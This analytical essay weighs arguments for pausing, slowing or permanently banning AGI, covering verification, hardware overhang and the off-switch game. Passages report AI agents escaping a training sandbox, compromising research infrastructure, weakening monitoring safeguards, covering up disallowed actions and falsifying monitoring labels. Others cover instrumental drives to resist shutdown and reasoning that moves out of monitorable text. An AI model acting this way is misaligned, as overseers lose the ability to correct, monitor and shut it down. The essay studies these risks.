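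This also answers the common objection that safety researchers need frontier models to work on. They do, but a pause in training wouldn't take away the ones they have, though a pause in testing might. But in 2029 somebody may apply Amodei's comparison to the models of 2026 and call them bacteria. A model that successfully hides its aims for months may behave in ways that no current model does, and nobody can study that behaviour before it exists.

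The objection is therefore stronger against a long halt than against a slowdown. Ten years of research on one generation of models would probably yield less and less, whereas an extra year with each generation would keep giving researchers new models to study. Each new generation would also bring new danger, however, so a slowdown won't satisfy someone who thinks the next one might be fatal.

A pause gives developers time for safety work but doesn't make them do it. Under a fixed-term pause, a company that can't train a bigger model can use its chips and engineers to sell more of the old one for six months, then carry on as before. A conditional prohibition gives it a better reason to do the work, because a company that neglects its safeguards can't move on to a bigger model. But its real incentive is to meet the condition, and Finke expects developers to put substantial effort into satisfying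 whatever condition an agreement sets, regardless of its purpose.

### Who else has to slow down

In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described leading developers as agreeing that they might soon need to slow down, though none could risk doing so alone. But OpenAI says that in September it paused training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a training sandbox. The pause evidently didn't ruin the company, so a developer can stop briefly on its own, though a year-long pause might be ruinous.

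If only careful companies stop, careless ones will have the most capable AI. Most supporters of a slowdown therefore want it to bind everyone. The 2023 signatories wanted a pause that included all the key developers, and wanted governments to impose one if companies didn't act quickly. Amodei's second step also needs governments, because some kinds of coordination between competitors may be illegal. Meta has refused to coordinate, and it isn't clear what he would do about that if the US government didn't force the company to.

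China is the harder case, and the arithmetic is unfavorable to Amodei's position. If American companies slow down and Chinese companies don't, the time the Americans gain for safety work before China catches up equals their lead, however much they slow down. Finke estimates that the best American models are about seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones. If American companies dropped to half speed, China would catch up after fourteen months. The Americans would have made seven months' progress in that time, so they would have gained seven months for safety work. If they dropped to a quarter of their speed, China would catch up sooner, but the Americans would still gain seven months.

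Amodei wants a delay of a year or two, and he wants the United States to keep its lead. Both are possible only if China also slows down or the lead grows. The limits he wants on chip sales to China might increase the lead, but they might also make Chinese officials less willing to negotiate over the third step. This calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would probably slow down somewhat if those models improved more slowly.

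### Checking that they have

Most plans for an international agreement rely on counting chips. Developers have trained their largest models in enormous data centres, which are hard to hide, so a treaty could limit the number of operations used to train any one model. A training run of 10^26 operations would take about 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022, a hundred days, and inspectors could find a data centre large enough to hold that many chips.

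In the same reply to OpenAI, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. The pseudonymous forum user backslashN (2026) called this really bad news for agreements that depend on checking computing power, in *backslashN's Shortform*. If developers can build frontier models with smaller clusters, inspectors have to look for many more buildings. Another user replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's best models to have used more. Even if they did, a treaty that covered only the largest runs would still miss models that advanced the frontier.

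Governments could set the limit on training computation lower, but they would have to keep lowering it as methods improved, and it would start to restrict scientists and small companies who threaten nobody. Finke concedes that such a limit wouldn't really pause AI development. Developers would keep improving their data and algorithms while staying under it, so in practice it would only slow development.

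Evaluators who work inside a company can see much more than someone counting chips from outside. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that some regulators place in banks. In October Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR this kind of access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Inspectors like these could notice if a company was using a forbidden method or had moved all its effort into reinforcement learning. But the company has to let them in, and it could do its secret work somewhere else. China or the United States might also refuse to admit foreign inspectors to its laboratories.

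Some researchers have suggested building locks into the chips, so that each country in an agreement could shut down the others' data centres. Finke assumes these locks won't be available. Without them, countries would comply mainly to protect their reputations, and that may not be enough if they think AGI will determine who runs the world.

### The jump afterwards

Even if everyone complies with a pause, factories keep making chips during it. When the pause ends, developers have far more computing power than anyone has used to train a model, and they could make a sudden leap in AI capabilities. People call this unused computing power a hardware overhang.

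A treaty that capped the size of training runs would slow AI progress, but not stop it, if methods kept improving. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that available computing power doubles every year and better methods make each unit of it three times as useful, so effective training power grows sixfold a year. If the treaty held training runs at their present size for two years while companies kept buying chips and improving their methods, the best model would end up with nine times the effective training power of today's. Without the treaty, it would have 36 times. Developers would still make about fifteen months of normal progress in those two years.

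When the treaty ends, companies switch on the chips they have been collecting, four times as many as they started with, and go from nine to 36 in one step. They are now where they would have been without the treaty, and nobody has had a chance to study the models in between. For every level of capability beyond that point, the treaty gives safety researchers no extra time.

This is a serious objection to a pause that ends all at once. Finke notes that a fixed end date creates a related problem, because developers who are confident that nobody will renew the agreement can spend its last months preparing a surge. Companies might buy fewer new chips if they couldn't use them for training, which would help. But they also need chips to run the models they already sell, and they could later switch many of those chips to training.

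The objection is weaker against limits that rise gradually, as Finke envisages. In the example, suppose that after two years the treaty lets training runs double in size each year instead of lifting the limit. Nobody makes a jump, and for as long as the rule lasts, developers stay about nine months behind where they would otherwise have been. That is a real but modest delay for two years of restriction. To gain more time, governments would also have to limit methods or the supply of chips.

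### How a pause would end

A temporary halt can also become close to permanent. In 1976 California banned new nuclear power stations until the federal government approved a technology for permanently disposing of their most dangerous waste. Decades later the government still hadn't approved one.

Supporters of a pause cite molecular biology as a precedent. In 1974 a group of leading biologists called on their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers largely held off, met at Asilomar in California the following February, agreed on safety guidelines and went back to work. But the profession was small and had little money at stake. The biologists could also describe the main danger, an engineered microbe getting out, well enough to know what containment would involve, which nobody can yet do for AGI.

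The money to be made from AI makes a permanent halt less likely than California's experience suggests. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei, who wrote in January that AI is "such a glittering prize" that civilisation will find it very difficult to restrain it at all. A pause is probably more likely to collapse early than to outlive its purpose. Still, an agreement strong enough to hold when trillions of dollars are at stake might also last long after it was needed. The AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence built with anything like present methods to kill everyone, would much rather have a halt that lasts too long than one that ends too soon.

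Existing treaties offer little guidance about when an agreement should end. Finke looked at eight sets of agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none that specified when its purpose would be fulfilled. Most do have rules for countries that want to leave before then. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, for example, and North Korea announced its departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next year.

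Finke compares seven ways of loosening an AI agreement. The main difficulty is that the conditions that are easiest to check indicate the least about danger. Anyone can tell when five years have passed. A long period without AI accidents is also fairly easy to confirm, but it might show only that the restrictions were working, and someone who wanted to keep them could cause an accident. Progress in safety research and in society's preparations would be the most accurate condition, but it is harder to verify and has little precedent.

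Even a precise test can make an AI system seem safer than it is. In one test Finke describes, people spent a combined 3,000 hours trying to make a system produce harmful output in ten test cases, and no single tester succeeded in all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. If a pause had been set to end when a system passed the first round, it would have ended despite this weakness.

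Finke's own proposal is a five-year agreement. During that time a new international organisation would work out the conditions under which developers could go further, covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. Any country could withdraw at four months' notice if something extraordinary happened. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so countries that had kept to the limit would have time to respond if an outsider began building one. That reasoning looks weaker after Kaplan's disclosure, because a country might be able to build a dangerous model in data centres it already had.

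More importantly, if the countries can't agree on the conditions, Finke's plan lets them extend the agreement by two years or end it. A government that wanted the restrictions to lapse could therefore reject every condition the organisation proposed, reject the extension, and wait. Under the 2025 statement, the ban stays if there is no consensus that superintelligence is safe. Two people who want the same test for AGI could therefore support rules that would allow it decades apart, depending on whether developers may go ahead when the experts disagree.

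## The case for never building AGI

A permanent prohibition on AGI is one that no test could ever end. Some people would allow AGI if researchers proved they could build one that was safe and did what people intended. These people want a conditional prohibition, even if they expect it to last for centuries. They include some of the best-known opponents of superintelligence.

### Yudkowsky and Soares

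The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), doesn't mention any conditions. Their argument is roughly this:

1. Developers don't write an AI's aims into it. They train a huge network of numbers until it performs well, and nobody can read its aims off the numbers.
2. Training therefore leaves the AI with aims that differ from the ones its developers had in mind.
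3. A superintelligence with such aims would have other uses for the energy and materials that people need to live, and a reason to stop people interfering.
4. It would succeed, because it would be much better than people at planning and inventing.
5. Developers couldn't learn from the mistake, because it would kill them too.

Much of the dispute is about the second step. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which selected people's ancestors for having children but produced people who use contraception. Critics answer that developers, unlike evolution, can inspect the results and correct them, and that current models mostly do what people ask. But an AI too weak to get away with misbehaving might behave well whatever its aims were, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of how a much stronger AI would behave.

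Even if all five steps are right, they are about how developers build AI now. Yudkowsky and Soares limit their prediction to superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and the present understanding of AI, in a sentence quoted in a Lawfare review. They also write that the alignment problem "is possible to solve in principle". Their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, but a footnote to its communications strategy, MIRI (2024), says that never building smarter-than-human systems "would be tragic". So Yudkowsky and Soares want a global ban that ends when somebody knows how to build superintelligence safely.

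### Bans with no end date

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill on 3 September 2026 that comes closer to a strict "never". It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules in place. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence.

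*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include AI that merely matches people across a broad range of tasks, which most people would call AGI. On the day they announced the bill, OpenAI released a model that Brockman said might qualify as AGI. If he was right, the ban could cover a product already on sale, and the new agency would have to supervise its destruction. Anyone who tried to evade the ban could face up to twenty years in prison.

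The ban is "permanent" only in the sense that it has no end date, and a later Congress could repeal it. Sanders mainly argues that companies are losing control of their technology, a problem that could be solved. Lawmakers still have a reason not to make a solution the legal condition for lifting the ban, because companies would try to satisfy the condition without solving the problem. Someone could therefore vote for a permanent ban and hope that a later generation repeals it.

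The protest group Stop AI goes further. It wants governments to ban AGI permanently and to set up an agency whose members must all believe that nobody can ever solve the problem of controlling it. That requirement would make the agency unlikely to recognize a solution if somebody found one.

### Relinquishment

The idea of giving up a dangerous technology altogether became prominent in April 2000, when Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. Joy worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robots more intelligent than people. All three might produce things that copy themselves, and a small group might be able to make such things without the rare materials a nuclear bomb requires. He proposed "relinquishment", or not developing the most dangerous technologies and limiting the pursuit of some of the knowledge behind them.

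Joy's main precedent was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries. The precedent is mixed, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning these weapons and then secretly built an enormous programme to make them. Joy also acknowledged that verifying compliance would be harder for technologies with commercial uses.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil shared many of Joy's fears but rejected his remedy. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that abandoning whole fields would deny treatments to people with cancer and drive research underground, where the least responsible people would have a monopoly on it. He preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which nanotechnologists, for example, could give up only machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment. Many people who now want to ban AGI but keep AI for particular tasks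 are closer to Kurzweil than to Joy.

### Nobody could control it

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, is probably the best-known academic who wants a permanent ban. His argument has four steps:

1. To control a superintelligence, people would have to ensure that it never made a catastrophic mistake, however much it changed and whoever tried to hack it.
2. Nobody can guarantee this for complex software, least of all for software smarter than they are.
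3. Anything less than a guarantee is too little when one mistake could kill everyone.
4. So nobody should ever build it.

He said on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that developers are trying to build a "perpetual safety machine", which he thinks is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine.

*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) makes the technical case, distinguishing four kinds of control with the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, in the middle of the motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over where it's safe. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and finds a rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order, and drives the passenger to the gym because exercise would do them good. Yampolskiy argues that moving along this list only replaces one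 problem with another, since an AI that obeys people will carry out their stupid and malicious orders, and an AI that acts on its own judgment of what is best for them has taken control away from them.

Yampolskiy argues that explicit control can't be complete, because an AI ordered to "Disobey!" can't obey without disobeying. But a perfectly loyal butler couldn't follow that order either, and nobody would conclude that the butler was dangerous. Yampolskiy also argues that people can't predict a superintelligence's decisions, since anyone who could would be just as intelligent. That may be true of each decision, but a weak chess player who can't predict a grandmaster's moves can still predict who will win. Safety requires only predictions about outcomes, such as that the AI won't kill anyone, though these might also be very hard to make.

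Another argument uses Rice's theorem (1953), which states that no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The theorem applies to safety because some programs are safe and others aren't. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, extends the result to AI that rewrites itself. Even if someone has certified a system as safe today, no algorithm can always determine whether it will still be safe after its next change.

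But developers don't need to be able to check every possible program, because they can choose to build one that they know how to check. No algorithm can tell for every program whether it will ever stop, but anyone can see that a program that only prints one word will stop. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) makes this argument and proposes building AI from parts that developers have proved to be aligned.

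Gumbau Mezquita accepts that someone could verify one fixed system at one moment, but argues that a system that can always be certified is no longer general. The argument relies on a definition of AGI that includes open-ended self-modification. Human scientists do much of their intellectual work without rewriting their own brains, and an AGI might too. For now, this objection shows only that the theorem doesn't rule out a safe AGI. Nobody knows how to prove anything comparable about a system as large as today's leading models.

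Yampolskiy also argues that every security system fails given enough time. If an AGI had a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe every year, the chance of getting through a thousand years without one would be about 37%, and it would keep falling towards zero after that. But if the risk were 1% in the first year and then halved every year, the total risk for all time would be only about 2%. Yampolskiy expects the danger to grow as AI becomes more capable. He may be right, but the theorems don't establish that.

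Yampolskiy took a less absolute position in his 2020 paper than he does now. He wrote that a compromise between capability and control could be very beneficial with only limited risk, and suggested considering "limited moratoriums" and partial bans. He has also told Info-Tech Research Group that one of his proofs might contain a mistake. When the host of The Great Simplification asked whether companies might secretly know how to control AI, he said this "would solve the whole problem". He seems to want a permanent ban because he is sure nobody will ever meet the condition for lifting it, which is knowing how to control AI.

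### A safe AGI could still take too much

Other people object to what an AGI would do to human life even if it worked perfectly. Their argument goes like this:

1. AGI would do nearly all useful work better and more cheaply than people.
2. Employers and governments would then stop needing most people.
3. Being needed gives people a purpose and makes the powerful listen to them.
4. Nothing else would do this as well, and losing it would be worse than going without AGI.

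Yampolskiy himself doesn't worry much about people losing their purpose. He points out that retired people go fishing and see their friends, and he expects virtual worlds to offer plenty more to do. People also still play chess, decades after computers became better at it. But nobody ever needed chess players to win, whereas surgeons take pride in their job partly because they know the patient would otherwise have died.

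The argument about power is harder to answer. A petition on Change.org, *Stop the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI)*, points out that workers won better conditions by refusing to work, and claims that people will lose their political voice once AI can replace them at work. Retired people can't strike, but politicians still court them because they vote. However, a president who ignores an election needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and AGI could replace them too.

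Even so, someone with this worry might accept AGI if a constitution or treaty reliably prevented a few people from controlling it. They would then want a prohibition with a political condition. Meeting that condition wouldn't prevent people from giving up control voluntarily. Joy's article quoted a passage on this risk from the manifesto of Ted Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. In it, people let machines make more and more decisions because the machines decide better, until society is too complicated to run without them and switching them off would be suicide. If the decisions really are better, it isn't obvious that people have lost anything except the ability to change their minds about relying on machines.

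Stop AI goes further, believing that human thought should "always remain at the forefront of intelligence". No safety proof or fairer division of the profits could satisfy someone who believes this, because they object to anything that thinks better than people. It's also a lot to expect patients with diseases that AGI could cure to die so that humans can remain the most intelligent beings on Earth.

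Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* makes a different case against a controllable superintelligence. It warns that the owners might use it to create digital minds that replace the human species, and accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of wanting that outcome. But this is an objection to one use of superintelligence, and owners who controlled it could choose not to use it that way.

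### Nobody asked

The remaining argument for "never" is that building AGI puts everybody's life at risk, and it's wrong to impose a serious risk on people who haven't consented to it. Most people haven't, and some never will. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, says in Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban* that "no one's really asked almost anybody else" whether they want the path that AI companies have chosen. Another document from Stop AI accuses OpenAI of "knowingly risking everyone's lives".

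If the consent objection requires everyone to agree, it forbids far too much, including driving, which puts pedestrians at risk without asking them. Societies usually allow such risks when they are small, most people benefit and an elected government sets the rules. Someone can reply that AGI is different because it might kill everyone and nobody could opt out, but then the objection depends on how large the risk is.

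A less demanding version would be satisfied by a fair vote, or by the strong public support that the October 2025 statement requires. This version supports refusing AGI until voters agree to it, rather than for ever.

Like building AGI, banning it affects people without their consent, including patients who would have accepted the risk. Most people think killing someone is worse than failing to save them, which favours the ban. But a government that enforces a ban also stops others from trying to save people.

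### If somebody solved alignment

If researchers solved alignment, with evidence good enough to convince Yampolskiy, his argument would fail. Most of the argument from consent would fail too, because there would be little risk left to consent to. People could still object that a few companies had changed everyone's lives without asking, but a referendum might settle that.

The argument about work and power would still hold if alignment were solved. In one respect it would get stronger, because an AGI that reliably does what its owners want is a better replacement for workers and soldiers than one that might turn on its owners. The argument still depends on a technical belief, since somebody who thinks AGI will always be too expensive for most jobs has less to fear. But no discovery about safety would refute it, so an engineer who expected to solve alignment by 2030 could consistently say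 that nobody should ever build AGI.

### Never is a long time

Supporters of a permanent ban have to show that it's better than a five-hundred-year ban. Even if AGI built today would almost certainly kill everyone, five centuries of research might make it very safe, and a permanent ban would forgo all its benefits after that. The usual reply is that narrow AI, built for one kind of task, can provide most of the benefits. Yampolskiy's favourite example is a system that only predicts how proteins fold. Nobody knows how many diseases could be cured using tools like this and how many would need more general AI.

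AGI might also protect people from other dangers, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these dangers have a 1% chance of wiping out humanity each century, that AGI would eliminate this risk, and that building it carries a one-off 10% risk of extinction. It would then take just over a thousand years for humanity's chance of having survived to be higher with AGI than without it. That's a poor reason to build AGI this decade, especially if waiting would reduce the 10% risk, but it counts against never building it.

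### Keeping the ban

Yampolskiy's complaint about perpetual safety machines also applies to a permanent ban, which governments would have to enforce every year without a serious lapse. He says that not building something is easy, which is true for one person, but it's much harder to keep every government and company on Earth from building it forever. A ban that eventually failed would still have given people extra decades or centuries of life, but so would a long conditional prohibition.

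The technical limits would have to get tighter, too. Stop AI wants to start by destroying any neural network that took more than 10^25 operations to train, roughly what GPT-4 needed. It admits that better methods will make this limit obsolete, so it wants to lower the limit to 10^12. If methods became three times as efficient every year, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today would take only 10^12 in about 27 years. Efficiency probably can't improve that fast for that long, particularly if governments restrict research, but a permanent ban has to last much longer than 27 years.

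The lower limit would also ban most of the AI that Stop AI says it would allow. The group compares 10^12 operations to the power of IBM's Watson computer, but Watson's figure was per second and the limit is for a whole training run. A modern phone can do 10^12 operations in about a second. Training AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-folding system, took more than a billion times that number.

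A looser rule could allow narrow AI and ban only general AI, but the line between them is hard to enforce. A company might start with a program that designs drugs, then add one that reads medical papers, one that plans experiments and one that writes software for the laboratory. In a 2020 paper, Yampolskiy recommended investigating such collections of narrow systems as a safer alternative to one all-powerful AI, but warned that together they "may act as an AGI". Regulators could test the whole collection instead of each program, but they would have to test it again whenever someone connected a new program.

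## The technical beliefs behind the positions

People with the same values can disagree about when to build AGI because they disagree about what it will be like and how soon it could exist. Six factual beliefs come up often in these arguments. Each tends to make people favor building AGI either earlier or later, though for most of these beliefs, some sensible people draw the opposite conclusion.

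### AGI is near, and current methods can reach it

This combines the claim that somebody could build AGI within about ten years with the claim that they could do it with larger and better-trained versions of today's models. Someone who expects a completely new method to appear in 2030 would accept the first claim but not the second.

The main argument is that models have kept improving for years and show no clear sign of stopping. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the length of task an AI agent can complete half the time. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) quotes a researcher at a leading AI company who said in the summer of 2025 that this length was doubling about every four months. The researcher thought agents might need five more doublings to manage 40-hour tasks,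 which would take until about spring 2027.

Forecasts have moved earlier. The 2047 date from Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey was thirteen years earlier than in a similar 2022 survey. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets and models based on trends in computing power now centre on the 2030s. They think the shift is more credible because several independent methods show it, although the forecasters were all watching the same model releases.

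Agents are less successful at the tasks researchers actually give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI's agents finished, without human intervention, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. If METR's trend had continued from the summer of 2025, agents would by October have completed half of the METR tasks that take a person well over ten hours. The two measures aren't directly comparable, and OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Still, the difference suggests that success on well-defined tasks exaggerates how much ordinary work an agent can handle.

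The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that a growing number of researchers think language models are a dead end and want new architectures. Language models have improved steadily on the abilities that researchers measure, but they could still lack an important ability that researchers don't measure. How close AGI is also depends on how it is defined. Brockman, for example, thinks OpenAI may already have built it.

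If AGI is near, researchers have little time to learn how to control it, so this belief should usually make people want to slow down. Someone who thinks AGI is sixty years away can leave a pause to a later generation. But for someone with an incurable disease, hurrying only makes sense if AGI is near enough for a few years to matter. A safety researcher might also want AGI soon if it comes from language models, which write out much of their reasoning in words, because a later design might reason in a way nobody can read.

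### Advanced AI will have drives of its own

A drive here means an AI's persistent tendency to seek something nobody asked it to seek, such as more computing power. It doesn't have to involve feelings or consciousness.

The main argument is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would seek the same means. This would apply, for example, to one AI that aims to cut a supermarket's electricity bill and another that aims to prove geometry theorems. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out a version of the thesis in 2008, and Bostrom later developed it.

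1. Each AI chooses its actions by how far they would advance its goal.
2. Neither can do much for its goal once somebody has switched it off, or given it a different goal.
3. Each could do more with extra money, computing power and access to other systems.
4. A capable enough AI would work all this out.
5. So each would try to stay on, keep its goal and gain resources, unless something in its goal or its circumstances gave it a stronger reason not to.

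Nobody needs to program a survival instinct into either machine. The supermarket's AI has a reason to stay on because the electricity bill will go up again if it is switched off.

The argument is weakest at its beginning and end. Many AI systems don't plan far ahead to achieve a goal. A model that translates a letter and then stops has little to gain from continuing to run. An AI with a modest goal, such as cutting the bill by 10%, also has less to gain from extra power than one with an unlimited goal, although power might still make success slightly more certain. And developers can try to supply the stronger reason by training an AI to accept correction.

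Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a mathematical version of this argument in 2021. They showed that in many simple environments, most possible goals make it best to keep options open, which often means avoiding shutdown. But developers don't pick an AI's goals at random. The theorem is more worrying for someone who thinks, like Yudkowsky and Soares, that developers have little control over which goals an AI gets.

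Developers have now seen a lot of behaviour that looks like this. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude and other systems have used cyber exploits against real people and systems and tried to cover up actions their developers had disallowed. In July, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* described cases in which models from several companies sabotaged code, helped with fraud or falsified labels meant for monitoring AI.

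These findings show that models sometimes use methods nobody wanted and hide them, but they are weaker evidence that models have lasting drives. An agent that conceals a shortcut may only be protecting its chance of finishing the task, with no reason to conceal anything afterward. The more frightening version of the belief requires an AI to pursue the same aim for months across unrelated tasks. But companies are trying to build agents that work on long projects with less supervision, and the first step of the argument would describe those agents better.

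People who expect AI to have drives of its own should generally want AGI later or never. But the same belief might reassure a human rights lawyer. An AGI that does exactly what its owner says will carry out an atrocity if a dictator orders one, while an AGI with its own aims might refuse. A lawyer who thought those aims were likely to be decent could be less keen on delay.

### People can always switch it off

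For people to always be able to switch an AI off, they have to notice that something is wrong, be willing to switch it off, and succeed everywhere it is running. They have to do this even when the AI is better than they are at planning.

People usually argue that an AI could be switched off because computers need electricity and people control the buildings that house them. A more interesting argument is that a well-designed AI wouldn't object to being switched off. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argued this in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), which treats the switch as a game between a person and a machine that tries to do what the person wants but is unsure what that is.

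Suppose the machine is considering whether to reschedule every operation in a hospital. It assigns a probability of 0.6 to this plan being worth +10 to the hospital's director, and 0.4 to its being worth −10. It can carry out the plan, switch itself off, or propose the plan and leave the director free to switch the machine off.

| What the machine does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Goes ahead | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2 |
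| Switches itself off | 0 |
| Lets an informed director decide | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

The machine does best by letting the director decide, because the director will allow a good plan and stop a bad one. Its uncertainty about the plan therefore gives it a reason to leave the switch alone. If it were certain the plan was good, it would gain nothing by asking.

This result depends on several assumptions, including that the director is a good judge. If the director makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, letting them decide is worth 6 − 10*e*, which falls to 2 when *e* is 0.4. At that point, deferring is no better than going ahead. More generally, if the machine assigns probability *p* to the plan being good, it should defer only if *e* is less than 1 − *p*. If *p* is 99%, the director must be wrong less than 1% of the time. So the incentive to defer shrinks as the machine becomes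 more confident, even if its confidence is mistaken.

Asking also helps only if the delay does little harm. In an emergency, waiting could easily lose more than the four points that the machine gains by asking.

Above all, the machine has to value what the director values. Suppose instead that rescheduling the operations is worth 10 to the machine for some aim of its own, whether or not it suits the hospital. Asking first is worth only 6, because the machine expects the director to refuse 40% of the time, so it would do better to disable the switch and go ahead. The off-switch game is therefore a good argument for building machines that are uncertain about what people want, but it is little reassurance about a machine already built with the wrong aims.

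In practice, people have switched AI off when they needed to. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company shut down part of its training system on 20 July after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It later restored the system with much tighter restrictions. But this worked because OpenAI had discovered the problem and could shut down the service the agents relied on. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour, according to EconoTimes. If agents can do that, people may not know when to shut them down.

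People may also not want to switch AI agents off. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a survey of 101 people, in which the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. People who value agents that much will need a very good reason to switch them off.

Anyone who is sure that people can always switch AGI off should be more willing to build it soon, since they could undo their mistakes. But it also matters who controls the switch. A minister in a small country might worry that an American company could switch off the AGI that ran the country's hospitals and power stations, and so want to wait until the country could build its own.

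### Researchers can solve alignment in time

The claim is that before anyone builds an AI capable of permanently escaping human control, researchers will know how to make it pursue what they intend and how to check that it does. People may doubt this because they think alignment is very hard or that AGI is coming very soon.

Optimists argue that researchers now have capable models to study and can use AI to do much of the work. In its September report, OpenAI gives this as one of its reasons for building an automated AI researcher, which could work on safety and alignment as well as capabilities. But the company also says that it doesn't yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI, and that it can't assume safety will keep pace.

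EconoTimes reports that the number of weeks of work OpenAI put into safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any research area the company tracked. Some of the increase came from new hires and from staff who moved from other areas, partly because of the Hugging Face attack. The increase is encouraging, but weeks of work don't measure how much the research has found.

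Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, offers more direct evidence. Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding neural networks by breaking them into parts people could make sense of. On 3 December, Lindsey announced that the team now focuses more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within six to eighteen months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

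These decisions are discouraging for people who won't accept AGI until somebody can explain exactly how it works, but less so for people who would settle for reliable monitoring. Lindsey says the team changed direction partly because people need interpretability now, to investigate misbehaviour and catch it as it happens.

But one of the main ways developers catch it may be getting less effective. They read what a model writes while it works through a problem, and Lindsey worries that more of the thinking will happen outside the text. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than the older GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic hopes to compensate by inspecting models' internal activity directly. If that fails, language models will lose much of the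 advantage that might lead a safety researcher to prefer them to a later design.

On this evidence, people who expect AGI in two or three years can't count on alignment being solved first, though those who expect it in the 2040s have much more reason to hope it will be.

An optimist about alignment who isn't quite certain may be more willing to wait for AGI than a pessimist is, even though confidence about alignment should make a person readier to build it soon. If researchers will probably solve alignment by 2030, a two-year delay would reduce the risk and postpone AGI's benefits only briefly. Some pessimists might prefer to accept the risk if a solution will take until 2300, because waiting for it would deny those benefits to everyone now alive.

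### AI will sharply speed up its own development

Hardly anyone disputes that AI helps researchers work faster. The stronger claim is that better AI will build better AI so quickly that years of progress happen in months. The British mathematician I. J. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s.

The process accelerates if AI gets better at research faster than research gets harder. Suppose that the first improvement takes 12 months and that each improvement doubles the speed of research. If each one requires 50% more work than the last, the second takes nine months, the third takes less than seven, and in theory an unlimited number would fit into four years. If each one requires three times as much work as the last, the second takes 18 months and the third takes 27, so progress slows down even though the speed of research keeps doubling.

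Bottlenecks also limit how much research can speed up. If a quarter of the work can't go any faster, perhaps because researchers are waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips, doing everything else instantly would make research only four times as fast.

OpenAI calculated that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agents' time for every working day of human labour. Its November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates that the agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for running and serving models. In the six months to July, people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

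It is harder to tell how much faster research is going as a result. The Rundown AI reports that METR found Anthropic's models improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. But this was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) reports no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end, although some parts of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved.

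Google and METR could both be correct, because they examined different companies and used different tests. Even the larger figure is well short of an explosion. Doubling the speed of research is a big change, but an explosion would require research to speed up again with each new generation of models.

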